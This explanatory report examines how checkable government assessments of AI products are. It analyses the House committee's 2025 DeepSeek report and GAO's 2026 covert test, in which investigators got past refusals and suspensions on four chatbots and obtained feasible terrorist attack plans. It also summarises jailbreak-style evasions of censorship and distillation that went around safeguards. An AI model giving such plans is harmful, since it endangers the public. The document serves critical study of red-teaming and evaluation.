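# Methodological standards for government assessments of specific AI products

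## What government assessments of AI products are and what makes one checkable

A government assessment of an AI product is an official document that reports findings about a named AI model, product or company. Since 2024, legislatures, auditors, security agencies, regulators and specialised testing institutes have published them. They cover a range of products, including chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. The findings range from how well a model writes software to where an app stores its users' conversations. Officials use them to decide whether civil servants may install an app or which supplier a ministry may buy from.

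Such a finding can shut a company out of a market or give a ministry unwarranted confidence, so it matters whether anyone outside the government can check it. The methods for making findings checkable are new. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the US standards agency NIST, released draft guidance for comment. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, opens by stating that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

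General policy reports on AI differ from assessments of specific products. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, has published a report on generative AI that covers how developers test their models and what researchers think is wrong with those tests. The report does not judge any particular product, and a reader who doubts a passage can check it against the wider literature.

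Developers' own model documentation also names a product, and it often contains more test results than any government report. It has its own reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). But the company picks the tests, and GAO observed that developers may include results that show where their models beat the competition. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, in which the UK's AI Security Institute describes its own testing methods, gives freedom from that conflict of interest as its first argument for outside testing. A government assessment can also include the developer's results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) presents the developer's self-reported results next to the agency's own measurements, so readers have to keep track of the source of each number.

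### Four kinds of assessment

Legislative reports come from committees or from auditors who work for the legislature. A committee's members commission its reports, and its staff write them. A US congressional committee can subpoena documents and testimony, but a company with its people and records in China can mostly ignore a subpoena, so staff tend to rely on witnesses, press reports and whatever domestic firms provide. Legislators use the findings in bills and hearings and to put pressure on the executive. Auditors can also test a product by using it, which requires no special power of access, as GAO did when it covertly tested four chatbots in 2026.

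The executive starts national security reviews, either on a minister's order or on an agency's own initiative. Intelligence and cybersecurity agencies can draw on secret sources, and a defence ministry knows its suppliers through its contracts with them. These reviews inform decisions to ban products from government devices, warn the public or exclude suppliers from procurement, as when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026. Outsiders can usually check less in these reviews than in other kinds of assessment, because much of the evidence may be classified and a warning need not be based on any test of the model.

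In the cases compared here, the regulators that carry out technical examinations are data protection authorities, which open a case after a complaint or on their own initiative. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an authority can order a company to hand over information and can inspect its premises and equipment. It can then order the company to stop processing data, or fine it up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. These powers are strong, but the authority uses them to answer a legal question, such as whether the company had grounds to collect the data, and the answer may reveal little about how capable the model is.

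Safety institutes mainly test models. The two most relevant here are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and CAISI in the US. The US Commerce Secretary formed CAISI out of the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, and NIST's latest notices list it as CAISSI. Governments set the two institutes' agendas. For example, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the 2025 DeepSeek tests as a response to that directive.

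An institute can test an open-weight model without permission, because anyone can download and run the model's trained parameters. Access to closed models has depended mainly on agreements with their developers. The AI Security Institute wants these agreements to provide a "helpful only" version of the model alongside the one meant for release, and the ability to switch safeguards on and off and train the model further.

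The institutes usually test models with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that models can be compared. For tasks that take many steps, testers put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools, run commands and try again after an error. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists several uses of AISI's findings, including policy decisions, work with companies on their safeguards and deployment choices, and contacts with national security partners. In the United States, CAISI has an agreement to support evaluation during federal procurement.

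### What the name "DeepSeek" can refer to

Stoyanovich (2025), in *Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich*, introduced DeepSeek to a House subcommittee as a family of AI models, and in the next sentence moved on to the DeepSeek assistant, which had climbed to the top of Apple's US app store. Both uses of the name are correct, and there is at least one more. The name can mean:

- the weights, which are files of trained parameters that anyone can download and run on their own machines
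- the company's programming interface (API), through which other firms' software sends text to a model on DeepSeek's servers
- the phone app, which adds accounts, a privacy policy, code on the user's device and whatever filters the company chooses

An agency might find that the app sends users' conversations to servers in China. That would be a serious finding about the app, but it would have no bearing on a hospital that runs the downloaded weights on a computer with no internet connection, because no data leaves the building. A firm that uses the API does send its text to the company, but it doesn't put the company's code on anyone's phone. The finding could therefore justify a ban on the app, but not a ban on the weights.

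People can also mistake a behavior of the app for a behavior of the model. If the app refuses a question about Chinese politics, the refusal may come from the model's training, and so persist wherever the weights are run, or it may come from a filter on the company's servers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls this the credit assignment problem. A chat product may combine a model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and stored user preferences, and an outsider cannot tell which part produced a given answer. CAISI avoided the problem in 2025 by running DeepSeek's weights itself, so TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* could infer that the censorship CAISI found was in the model. Even then, results can depend on the language of the test. CAISI found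 another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English.

The hosting company also matters, because the same weights can have materially different capabilities on different hosts, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments' testing bodies. A host may shorten the amount of text the model can take in, or store its parameters at lower precision to save money. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI warned that tests through Z.ai's own API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. In the same report, CAISI measured GPT-5.5's capability with the system-level safeguards (the filters and monitors around the model) switched off, and measured its safeguards with them on. The capability scores therefore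 don't describe what the public can get from GPT-5.5.

### Three levels of checking

The easiest way to check an assessment is to follow a claim's footnote and see whether the cited document, exhibit or measurement supports it. This works for every kind of assessment, including those that involve no testing, but readers can't do it when the source is classified or anonymous. Even when the source supports the claim, that proves fairly little, because the source, such as a newspaper story, may be wrong.

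A harder check is to recompute the agency's scores from its raw results. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves the word "reproducibility" for this kind of check, in which the same data, code and methods give consistent results. People who test AI often use "reproducible" more loosely, for any finding that others can obtain again from the published method, materials and model version, and this looser sense is more useful for official reports. Recomputation turns up real problems. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they broke instructions down into their parts over repeated attempts, then audited the ranking without taking new measurements. Some model-and-prompt pairs had been measured more than once. Switching between two equally defensible rules for merging those repeats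 changed four of the eight rows and moved the headline figure by 7 percentage points, which readers could not have discovered from the table alone.

The most demanding check is to repeat the test and collect new data, which the National Academies call replication. To do this, an outsider needs the questions, the settings, the scaffold and the model. The model is often the hardest to get, because a hosted model runs on a company's servers and the company can alter or remove it at any time. Four of the eight models in Sarkar's study were gone from the hosting service within ten weeks, so nobody can run the study again as specified. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) was itself an attempt to replicate earlier results. Anthropic deprecated one of the Claude models it used while the study was under way, and the researchers had to finish those runs before the cut-off date.

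A silent change to a model is worse than a withdrawal, because the model keeps its name and the change is easy to miss. During the work for *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of machine translation, a hosted version of Google's Gemma 4 began to behave differently under identical code, parameters and prompts. The average answer shrank from 244 characters to 34, and 185 of 300 answers came back empty. Someone who repeated a government's test after such a change would get a different result and might wrongly accuse the agency of an error.

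Downloaded weights do not change, and Michaelov and colleagues conclude that they can support reliable evaluation, whereas closed models can do so only in principle. The researchers still advise keeping a copy, since a developer may take the files down. I would guess that most official tests of closed models stay repeatable for months at best.

 What does survive is the record of the model's outputs. An agency that publishes them keeps recomputation possible after the model itself has gone.

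A finding can pass all three checks and still be false. Sarkar compared the models' answers with an answer key and found that consistency could not be used to measure accuracy. A test can give the same wrong answer every time, or measure something other than what is named in the headline.

### Questions to ask of every assessment

Eight questions follow from all this, and they apply to a committee's report as much as to a laboratory test.

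- Who wrote the assessment, and who commissioned it? NIST announced the 2025 DeepSeek results with a statement from the Commerce Secretary that "American AI dominates". The politics do not make the numbers wrong, but they suggest where to look hardest. Authorship can now include software as well. Stoyanovich disclosed the use of ChatGPT for style in drafting her testimony, and GAO requires human review and verifiable sources for AI-generated content that informs its audits.
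- Which exact version did the assessors examine, and when? The 2025 evaluation covered three DeepSeek models, so a claim about "DeepSeek" that picks none of them is hard to test. For work done before a release, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed scheme for reporting evaluations, adds the question of whether the tested version differs from the released one.
- What access did they have, and with what settings? This covers weights, API or app, the language of the questions, the safeguards, the scaffold and the computing budget. CAISI notes that its scores on one well-known software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, scaffold and budget.
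- Where does each claim come from? The agency's own test, the company's figures, a press report and an intelligence source deserve different amounts of trust, and a single paragraph may rest on all of them.
- How did the test work, and how many items did it have? One thing to look for is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which can inflate its score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) traces it to copied benchmark files, to blog posts that discuss the solutions, and sometimes to developers who include the questions on purpose. A held-out benchmark, one that the tester keeps private, reduces the risk. It also prevents outsiders from repeating the test, and no agency can fully escape that trade-off.
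- How uncertain is the result? A confidence interval is a range that expresses the statistical uncertainty of a score. A model that answers 15 of 20 questions correctly scores 75%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 53% to 89%. With 375 of 500 correct, the score is the same and the interval is about 71% to 79%. Rankings are shakier than they look. When Sarkar repeatedly redrew the set of prompts at random, the bottom model stayed last 99% of the time, while the top model, measured on only three prompts, kept first place 68% of the time.
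- Did the company have a right of reply, meaning a chance to comment before or at publication? Its engineers may spot a misconfigured test that the agency missed. The AI Security Institute wants regular technical discussions with developers before and during testing, which should catch such mistakes, though a tester that depends on a company for access also has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A published reply lets readers judge the disagreement for themselves.
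- What did the assessors withhold, and why? There are good reasons to hold things back, among them attack methods, trade secrets and private test questions. The AI Security Institute speaks of sharing enough to earn trust "without revealing our full testing methodology". Tests that an agency ran and never reported are harder to excuse, and harder to notice. An agency can usually say that something is missing, and give the reason, without disclosing the thing itself.

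## The US House committee report on DeepSeek, 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. On 16 April, the House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) for the US House of Representatives, published a report on the company titled *DeepSeek Unmasked*. It has fourteen numbered pages, including 43 endnotes, and an appendix that charts the company's ownership. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, released it jointly. The report names no staff author or technical adviser. The committee presents the work as its own investigation and mentions no outside request for it.

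The committee reported that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, and that it covertly shapes its answers to fit Chinese Communist Party propaganda. The committee also found that DeepSeek very probably copied American models and appears to run on Nvidia chips, including tens of thousands that the US restricts from export.

The recommendations go well beyond DeepSeek. The committee asked for more money for export enforcement, controls on more types of chip, rewards for whistleblowers and chips that can verify their own location. It also proposed that federal agencies stop buying Chinese AI models and keep them off government devices. In a second group of recommendations, it asked national security agencies to track Chinese progress and plan for surprises.

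The report has no methods section, and the committee describes no test of its own. The report refers to "side-by-side tests" in which DeepSeek refused questions or repeated party talking points while American models gave more balanced answers. That sentence has no endnote, though a credit line on the same page names a WIRED article. The weight of each finding therefore depends on its source, which could be an outside analyst, a company whose documents the committee obtained, or someone with a stake in the outcome.

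### The 85% figure

The committee wrote that "it has been reported" that DeepSeek's chatbot alters or suppresses answers on politically sensitive topics "in 85% of cases". The endnote cites *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, a blog post by Webster, the chief executive of Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI systems. The figure comes from 1,360 prompts, about twenty for each sensitive topic. Promptfoo wrote some seed questions and generated the rest automatically. The company sent the prompts to R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies hosting a model, so it did not test DeepSeek's own app.

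R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Webster noticed that its stock nationalistic replies came without any. The test therefore counted an answer as censored if it lacked the marker that closes the reasoning. Of 1,360 answers, 1,156 (85%) were counted as censored.

Promptfoo published its prompts, settings and results, so this claim is one of the easiest in the committee's report to check. But the report's text leaves out the model version, the number of prompts and the scoring rule, and its endnote gives only the title, company and date.

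Promptfoo chose prompts that the party would probably want to censor, so the 85% is a rate among questions meant to trigger censorship. It doesn't apply to ordinary requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet. With 1,360 prompts, the random error is only about two percentage points, but another author's list of sensitive questions could have produced a quite different rate.

The test also had no baseline, and other companies' models might refuse some of the same prompts. One prompt asked how to get around media restrictions to broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei, an odd request because such views are legal in Taiwan. Webster planned to run the same test on American models next, but the committee cited no such comparison. The rule could also undercount, because it would miss a slanted answer that came with reasoning.

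The committee called the censorship "a calculated effort to expand the PRC's control over global information". Webster had guessed almost the opposite, that DeepSeek "did the bare minimum necessary" to satisfy the authorities. Promptfoo got past the refusals by asking for fiction or by leaving China out of the question. In March 2025 a tester for the Internet Governance Project (2025) used simple prompts of this kind and got R1 to state that President Xi is a dictator. The censorship also depends on the version of the model. Fortune (2025) used a laptop to run a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, and it answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. The committee's report includes none of this. The 85% figure comes from another party's analysis, which is fairly good for its narrow purpose.

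### China Mobile and the login page

DeepSeek stores data in China, as its privacy policy states. The committee went further and wrote that the data travels through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company.

On DeepSeek's links to China Mobile, the committee relied mainly on press coverage of work by Feroot Security, a Canadian cybersecurity firm. Tau (2025), in *Researchers link DeepSeek's chatbot to Chinese Mobile*, reported for the Associated Press that Feroot had deciphered obfuscated code on DeepSeek's web login page and found links to China Mobile's identity-checking systems. At the AP's request, Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary and Serge Egelman of Berkeley checked the finding, and both confirmed the links. None of the researchers saw data go to China Mobile during test logins in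 North America, although Reardon thought the code was probably active for some users or some login methods. They examined only the website, not the phone app.

The committee included the caveat that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed". This caveat is too weak, because it implies that the researchers had seen some transmission and were unsure only of the amount. A paragraph later, the committee dropped the caveat and wrote that DeepSeek "ensures that Americans' data is stored and transmitted" through networks that the Chinese government controls. It then extended the conclusion to the app.

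This is another party's analysis, which reached the committee through a news agency that had it checked. It supports a claim that DeepSeek's web login contained China Mobile code, but it does not show that any American's conversations went through China Mobile.

### Distillation and the interested witnesses

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. The committee "determined that it is highly likely" that DeepSeek had done this with leading American models, after meetings with US industry leaders who expressed "high confidence". The report doesn't define "highly likely" on a scale of probability terms like those intelligence analysts use, so readers can't tell whether it means 70% or 95%.

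The main evidence is a letter from OpenAI, which the committee quotes at length. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, which "can be used" for distillation. It added that the employees had used OpenAI's models to grade answers and filter training data, and that R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled those of OpenAI's models. An outsider could in principle investigate the resemblance, but only OpenAI can see the account activity. The endnote reads "Document on file with the Select Committee".

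The committee stated as fact that DeepSeek staff used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through a network of international banking channels. These claims are even harder to check because they have no endnote. The committee also called the distillation "unlawful", but the only rule it cited against the practice was OpenAI's terms of use, which are a contract.

The letter the committee obtained is in substance a competitor's statement. A month before the report, Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI to the White House science office, called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and proposed that friendly countries ban Chinese models that violate privacy and create security risks. OpenAI charges for its models, so it gains when governments exclude a free rival.

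OpenAI may still be right. It holds the logs, and its suspicions predate the committee's report. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported in January that Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data the previous autumn. But Microsoft is OpenAI's partner, so its account is not fully independent.

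The report also opens with a quotation from someone it identifies only as a "U.S. AI Executive", who put the American lead over China at "closer to three months" than to eighteen. It doesn't name the speaker or their company, date the quotation, or define "lead". The speaker might be well informed, but might equally want policy support that a narrow lead helps to justify. Readers can't judge either possibility, which makes the quotation a strange way to open an investigation.

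### Sixty thousand chips

The committee attributed its estimate of "at least 60,000 Nvidia chips" to SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyzes the chip industry. SemiAnalysis was more tentative. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that they "believe" DeepSeek has access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation. They also reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek, bought 10,000 older A100 chips in 2021, which brings the total to 60,000. The committee changed "around" to "at least" and wrote that DeepSeek "has" chips that it shares with High-Flyer, which uses them partly for trading. The free part of the article doesn't explain how SemiAnalysis arrived at the count and refers readers to a separate product for detail.

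The total also tells readers little about whether anyone broke the law. The committee's own breakdown is:

- 10,000 A100s, which according to SemiAnalysis High-Flyer bought before any export restrictions
- 10,000 H800s, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with the export rules
- 30,000 H20s, which Chinese companies could still buy when SemiAnalysis wrote, and which the committee wanted to bring under control
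- 10,000 H100s, the full-strength chip, which are the hardest to explain as ordinary purchases

To look for evidence of smuggling, the committee charted Nvidia's quarterly filings. Singapore's share of revenue rose as China's fell, yet chips shipped to Singapore accounted for under 2% of revenue. This is some of the committee's own analysis, and it sensibly concluded only that the pattern "raises questions".

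The committee was less careful about arrests. It wrote that Singapore had charged three people in connection with illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but the headline of the Reuters story it cited describes fraud charges that the media had linked to Nvidia chips.

### How the wording changed

On the day of publication, the majority issued the press release *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), and the Democrats issued *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). Most of the text is identical, including a misspelling of the name of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The releases evidently come from a common draft, so the differences between them were probably deliberate. Moolenaar summarized the findings again on 28 January 2026, in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that he alone signed for the House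 Select Committee on the CCP.

| Claim | Report | Majority release | Minority release | 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | 85% of cases on sensitive topics | "More than 85%" of responses | Manipulation, no figure | Manipulation, no figure |
| China Mobile | Connected infrastructure; extent of transmission "unconfirmed" | Infrastructure "linked" to it | Infrastructure "linked" to it | Data routed through infrastructure "tied to" a Chinese military company |
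| Distillation | "highly likely" | "was trained using material unlawfully obtained" | "was likely trained" on such material | "steals intellectual property" |
| Chips | "at least 60,000", an estimate | "over 60,000", "reportedly" | "over 60,000", "reportedly" | Restricted Nvidia chips, no number |

The majority stated the distillation claim without the report's uncertainty, while the Democrats' "likely" is slightly weaker than the wording of the report they had just endorsed. The Democrats also left out the 85% figure and an accusation against Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The majority included the accusation but muddled it, writing that Huang ordered a modified chip after restrictions in October 2023, whereas the report connects the order with the 2022 controls.

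Press reports changed the 85% figure further, turning it into two rates that Promptfoo had not measured. The Taipei Times (2025) wrote that DeepSeek altered or suppressed "up to 85 percent of responses", with no mention of sensitive topics. Taiwan News wrote that DeepSeek suppressed "more than 85% of Taiwan-related content".

### The case for the report

Much of this criticism holds the committee to a standard it never claimed to meet. The House's rules for committee reports cover recorded votes, cost estimates and dissenting views, among other things, but do not require a methods section. The committee's purpose was to investigate, and waiting for laboratory proof of distillation might have delayed its report indefinitely, since that proof would have to come from inside DeepSeek.

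The committee also obtained evidence that an outside researcher could not. OpenAI made its accusations in a letter to Congress, and knowingly lying to a congressional investigation is a crime, so the letter deserves more weight than a press statement. The staff collected Chinese corporate filings to trace DeepSeek's ownership. Many of the endnotes link to archived copies of web pages, which is good practice, and they let readers see where the committee overstated its sources.

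Bipartisan authorship also adds some credibility, because either party could have refused to sign a claim it thought was false. But it is a weaker check here than on most subjects, because members of both parties on this committee already regarded the CCP as a threat and had little reason to argue DeepSeek's side.

The committee included no response from DeepSeek in its report and didn't mention asking for one. It sent questions to Nvidia when it released the findings, too late for the answers to affect them. The report's low standard of proof is fine for deciding whom to question next. It is harder to defend as the basis for a government-wide ban on buying Chinese models, especially since the committee's evidence on data routing concerned DeepSeek's website and not the downloadable weights.

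Policymakers also risked drawing the wrong lesson from the report. Tech Policy Press paired the report with a March warning from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that it would be "a great mistake" to attribute DeepSeek's success merely to theft and propaganda.

### Later evidence

The general claim of censorship has held up well. In May 2025, *R1dacted* used R1 as an example of "local censorship", meaning behavior specific to one model that reflects the positions of its developer or affiliated institutions. CAISI later found censorship in weights that it ran itself. Moolenaar's letter cites a third test, in which the security firm CrowdStrike ran the full R1 on its own computer. Prompts that touched on subjects the party considers sensitive made seriously insecure code up to 50% more likely. CrowdStrike could not determine why, and the effect might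 be an accident of training. These findings do not establish 85% as the rate of censorship in ordinary use.

The 2026 letter repeats the accusation about China Mobile and cites only the 2025 report, so the committee had apparently found nothing it wanted to add.

Nvidia gave the committee internal records that, according to Moolenaar, show its engineers helped DeepSeek train more efficiently. His letter gives no count of DeepSeek's chips, but it quotes a figure of 2.788 million H800 hours for the full training of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. Ten thousand H800s could complete that training in under twelve days, so V3 didn't require anything like 60,000 chips, or any H100s. Moolenaar also quotes a phrase about the "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Both the phrase and the figure appear in the technical report that DeepSeek published in December 2024, so by themselves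 they are little evidence of what Nvidia contributed.

Other reports point toward smuggling, but of newer chips for later models. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a claim from unnamed sources that DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) cited an unnamed senior US official as saying that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. These reports make the committee's suspicion more plausible, but they don't add support for the figure of 60,000, which still rests on SemiAnalysis.

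Of the report's claims, the one about distillation gained the most support from later company statements. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee a new memo, which said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from (Taipei Times, 2026, citing Bloomberg). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek "with high confidence". Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations, and wrote that it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. The accounts had asked Claude to write out reasoning and to grade answers, much as OpenAI had described in 2025.

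Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls, but accusations from two companies with separate logs are stronger evidence than an accusation from one. An advisory from US security agencies in September 2026 made similar accusations. How much any of this contributed to R1 remains unclear. Anthropic gives no dates for the DeepSeek campaign, and the 150,000 exchanges are under 1% of the total it attributed to three Chinese laboratories. That is still a nontrivial amount of training data, since DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to teach smaller models to reason.

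At a hearing on 16 April 2026, exactly a year after the report was published, Mahmood (2026), a witness from the America First Policy Institute, cited its "highly likely" finding as evidence to the committee that had written it. Mahmood identified OpenAI's models as the ones DeepSeek had copied and said that independent reporting had corroborated the claims.

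## The US Government Accountability Office's covert test of four chatbots, 2026

The House committee relied on other people's tests, but GAO, which also works for Congress, ran its own for a 61-page report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, tried to get information for a terrorist attack in the United States, and succeeded with all four.

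Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI in ways that threaten national security or the economy. GAO dated its report 16 October 2026 and released it on 18 November. By then Hassan was about to take over the Senate's homeland security committee. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reported for the Associated Press that one of her first hearings would cover AI risks. The GAO report ends with concluding observations and has no recommendations section.

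### How GAO ran the test

GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios: an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It used usage statistics to identify the four most-used generative AI platforms as of April 2026. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labeled the platforms A to D. GAO tested each platform once, without the developers' knowledge.

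Each of these tests was a long series of exchanges. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the full report, describes the procedure. The investigators started with free individual accounts and prewritten prompts from published sources. These prompts failed on all four platforms, and the investigators then improvised, basing follow-ups on each platform's answers. During the tests they paid for Claude Pro, Google AI Pro and SuperGrok to get higher usage limits. GAO's rule was to stop once a platform had produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

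GAO reported that each platform produced its attack plan in less than 12 hours, and cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The investigators' prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusals, removal of information or account suspensions, but they got past these with what GAO calls common techniques.

GAO says in its summary that each platform gave details "such as specific targets, locations, timing, and attack methods". But the table beneath it shows that two platforms suggested a date and time, one suggested only a season, and one suggested no timing.

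### How GAO judged the plans

GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. According to Brinsa, the experts included a bomb squad commander and a director from an association of electric companies. Investigators also visited some of the suggested locations. They built nothing, and GAO acknowledged that it could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints.

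The site visits turned up mistakes. Mascaro reported that the roads were in the wrong place in one case and that an obstacle at the site would have hindered the plan in another. GAO still judged the information viable, meaning that someone could probably carry out a plan based on it. That definition doesn't cover whether the attack would succeed, which also depends on factors such as the weather and the police.

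The experts' assessment makes this much stronger evidence than a chatbot's fluent answer alone, but it is still opinion about plans that nobody carried out. GAO describes the result inconsistently. The findings section refers to "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor", which fits the evidence. The "Fast Facts" on GAO's web page, which anyone in a hurry will read instead, say that the prompts produced "verified, feasible attacks that would cause harm". That wording turns a judgment about information into a prediction about attacks.

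### What one test per platform can show

In spring 2026, a persistent user could get information that GAO's experts considered feasible from each of the four most popular chatbots. One successful attempt proves that a chatbot can fail in this way, no matter how often it refuses in other conversations.

Few specialists would have denied this beforehand, though. GAO had noted in an earlier briefing on the malicious use of generative AI that, according to NIST and others, no AI system can be fully secured. The test's main new finding is that the investigators needed only consumer accounts, common techniques and less than half of the time they had set aside.

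The test provides very little evidence about how often a platform would fail. For one success in one attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. If all four platforms had the same rate, which they may not, four successes in four attempts would narrow the interval to about 40% to 100%, enough to conclude that GAO was probably not just lucky. Even then, the rate would apply to GAO investigators with up to three working days each, who are very different from the typical user, or even the typical malicious user.

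The results also can't be used to determine which product is safer. Suppose one platform fails 90% of such tests and another fails 30%. If each is tested once, there is a 27% chance that both fail, and the table would then show the same result for both. GAO's random assignment prevents investigators from choosing an easier scenario for a favored company, but with two platforms per scenario, it cannot separate the effect of the platform from the effect of the scenario.

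The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of eleven outlets' coverage, notes that GAO's report describes the sample as not statistically significant and that the outlets varied in how much of that caveat they reported.

Simulated attacks in other fields show that a yes-or-no result can hide important differences. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of simulated intrusions at two infrastructure organizations. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), CISA's team eventually reached sensitive systems at both. A table like GAO's would therefore record both as failures. But one organization had stopped the first intrusion within minutes, and the team got further only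 because the exercise then continued on the assumption that an intruder was already inside. The other received alerts but largely let the attack continue.

### Would a search engine have done as well?

GAO wrote that the information "wasn't new", and that the platforms had turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The hours come from the test, but the weeks or months are an estimate of how long the work would take without AI. GAO mentions no group in its summary that attempted the work without AI.

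GAO could fairly easily have set up a comparison group. It could have given people of similar skill the same two scenarios and the same limit of 24 working hours, with a search engine instead of a chatbot. Experts could then have judged all the plans without knowing which tool each planner had used. The differences in time and quality between the groups would have measured what the chatbots contributed. GAO's claim would have had solid support if the searchers had needed three weeks. If they had finished in 15 hours with fewer mistakes about the sites, the finding would mainly have shown how much dangerous information is already public.

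To test its claim that generative AI empowers "less-skilled individuals" by filling gaps in their knowledge, GAO would have needed unskilled people in both groups. According to Brinsa, the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. An invented identity changes what a platform's safeguards can detect, but the person typing was still a professional investigator, who may have recognized a useful or wrong answer more quickly than a novice would.

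One reason to leave the comparison out is that it would mean asking more people to plan mass murder. GAO could also say that it was testing whether the safeguards hold, which requires no comparison group. If a company intends its product to refuse this kind of help and the product gives it, the safeguard has a gap even if a library would have been just as helpful. That is a good answer with respect to the companies' policies, but Hassan had asked about risks to national security, and the added risk depends on what an attacker could do without the chatbot.

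### What GAO disclosed and withheld

GAO named the four products but did not disclose which letter refers to which product. It also withheld the prompts and the details of the plans. Kevin Walsh, who led the work, said in an agency video that this was for safety, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported.

The case for withholding the prompts is strong because they are the dangerous part of the test. Anonymous results are also common in this kind of work. FEDweek's *Another Simulated Attack Finds Weakness in Agency Cyber Defenses* describes an inspector general's report that named the Commerce Department bureau targeted in a simulated attack but not the systems. Naming the chatbots would also have encouraged readers to rank them, which a single test of each can't support.

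The summary omits many details that would help readers and be harmless to publish. It gives no model versions, so "Claude" or "Gemini" could mean any of the models that those apps offered that spring. Free and paid accounts can also offer different models, and the investigators apparently switched to paid accounts on three platforms but kept a free one for ChatGPT. The summary doesn't give the number of prompts, the share that each platform refused, or the individual times behind "less than 12 hours". It also combines refusals, deleted content and suspended accounts in one table row. It would be useful to know which platforms did which, because a suspension might end an attempt that a refusal would delay by only a minute.

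As a result, an outsider can check that GAO's statements agree with each other and with the companies' letters, but can't recompute or repeat anything. GAO noted in an earlier assessment of generative AI that a lack of evaluation standards can make benchmark results hard to interpret. It can also make an improvised conversation with an unspecified model hard to interpret.

Readers have to rely on GAO's procedures instead. GAO carried out the work as a performance audit between December 2025 and October 2026, under government auditing standards that require sufficient and appropriate evidence. Those standards give some assurance that the conversations took place as described and that someone other than the investigators reviewed the file. However, they were not written for chatbots, and following them does not make up for a sample of only four tests.

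### The companies' replies

GAO did much better than the House committee on the right of reply. It interviewed officials from all four companies, printed their letters in full in appendices, and evaluated their views in the body of the report. The appendices run to about fourteen pages, of which Anthropic's letter takes up six and SpaceXAI's one.

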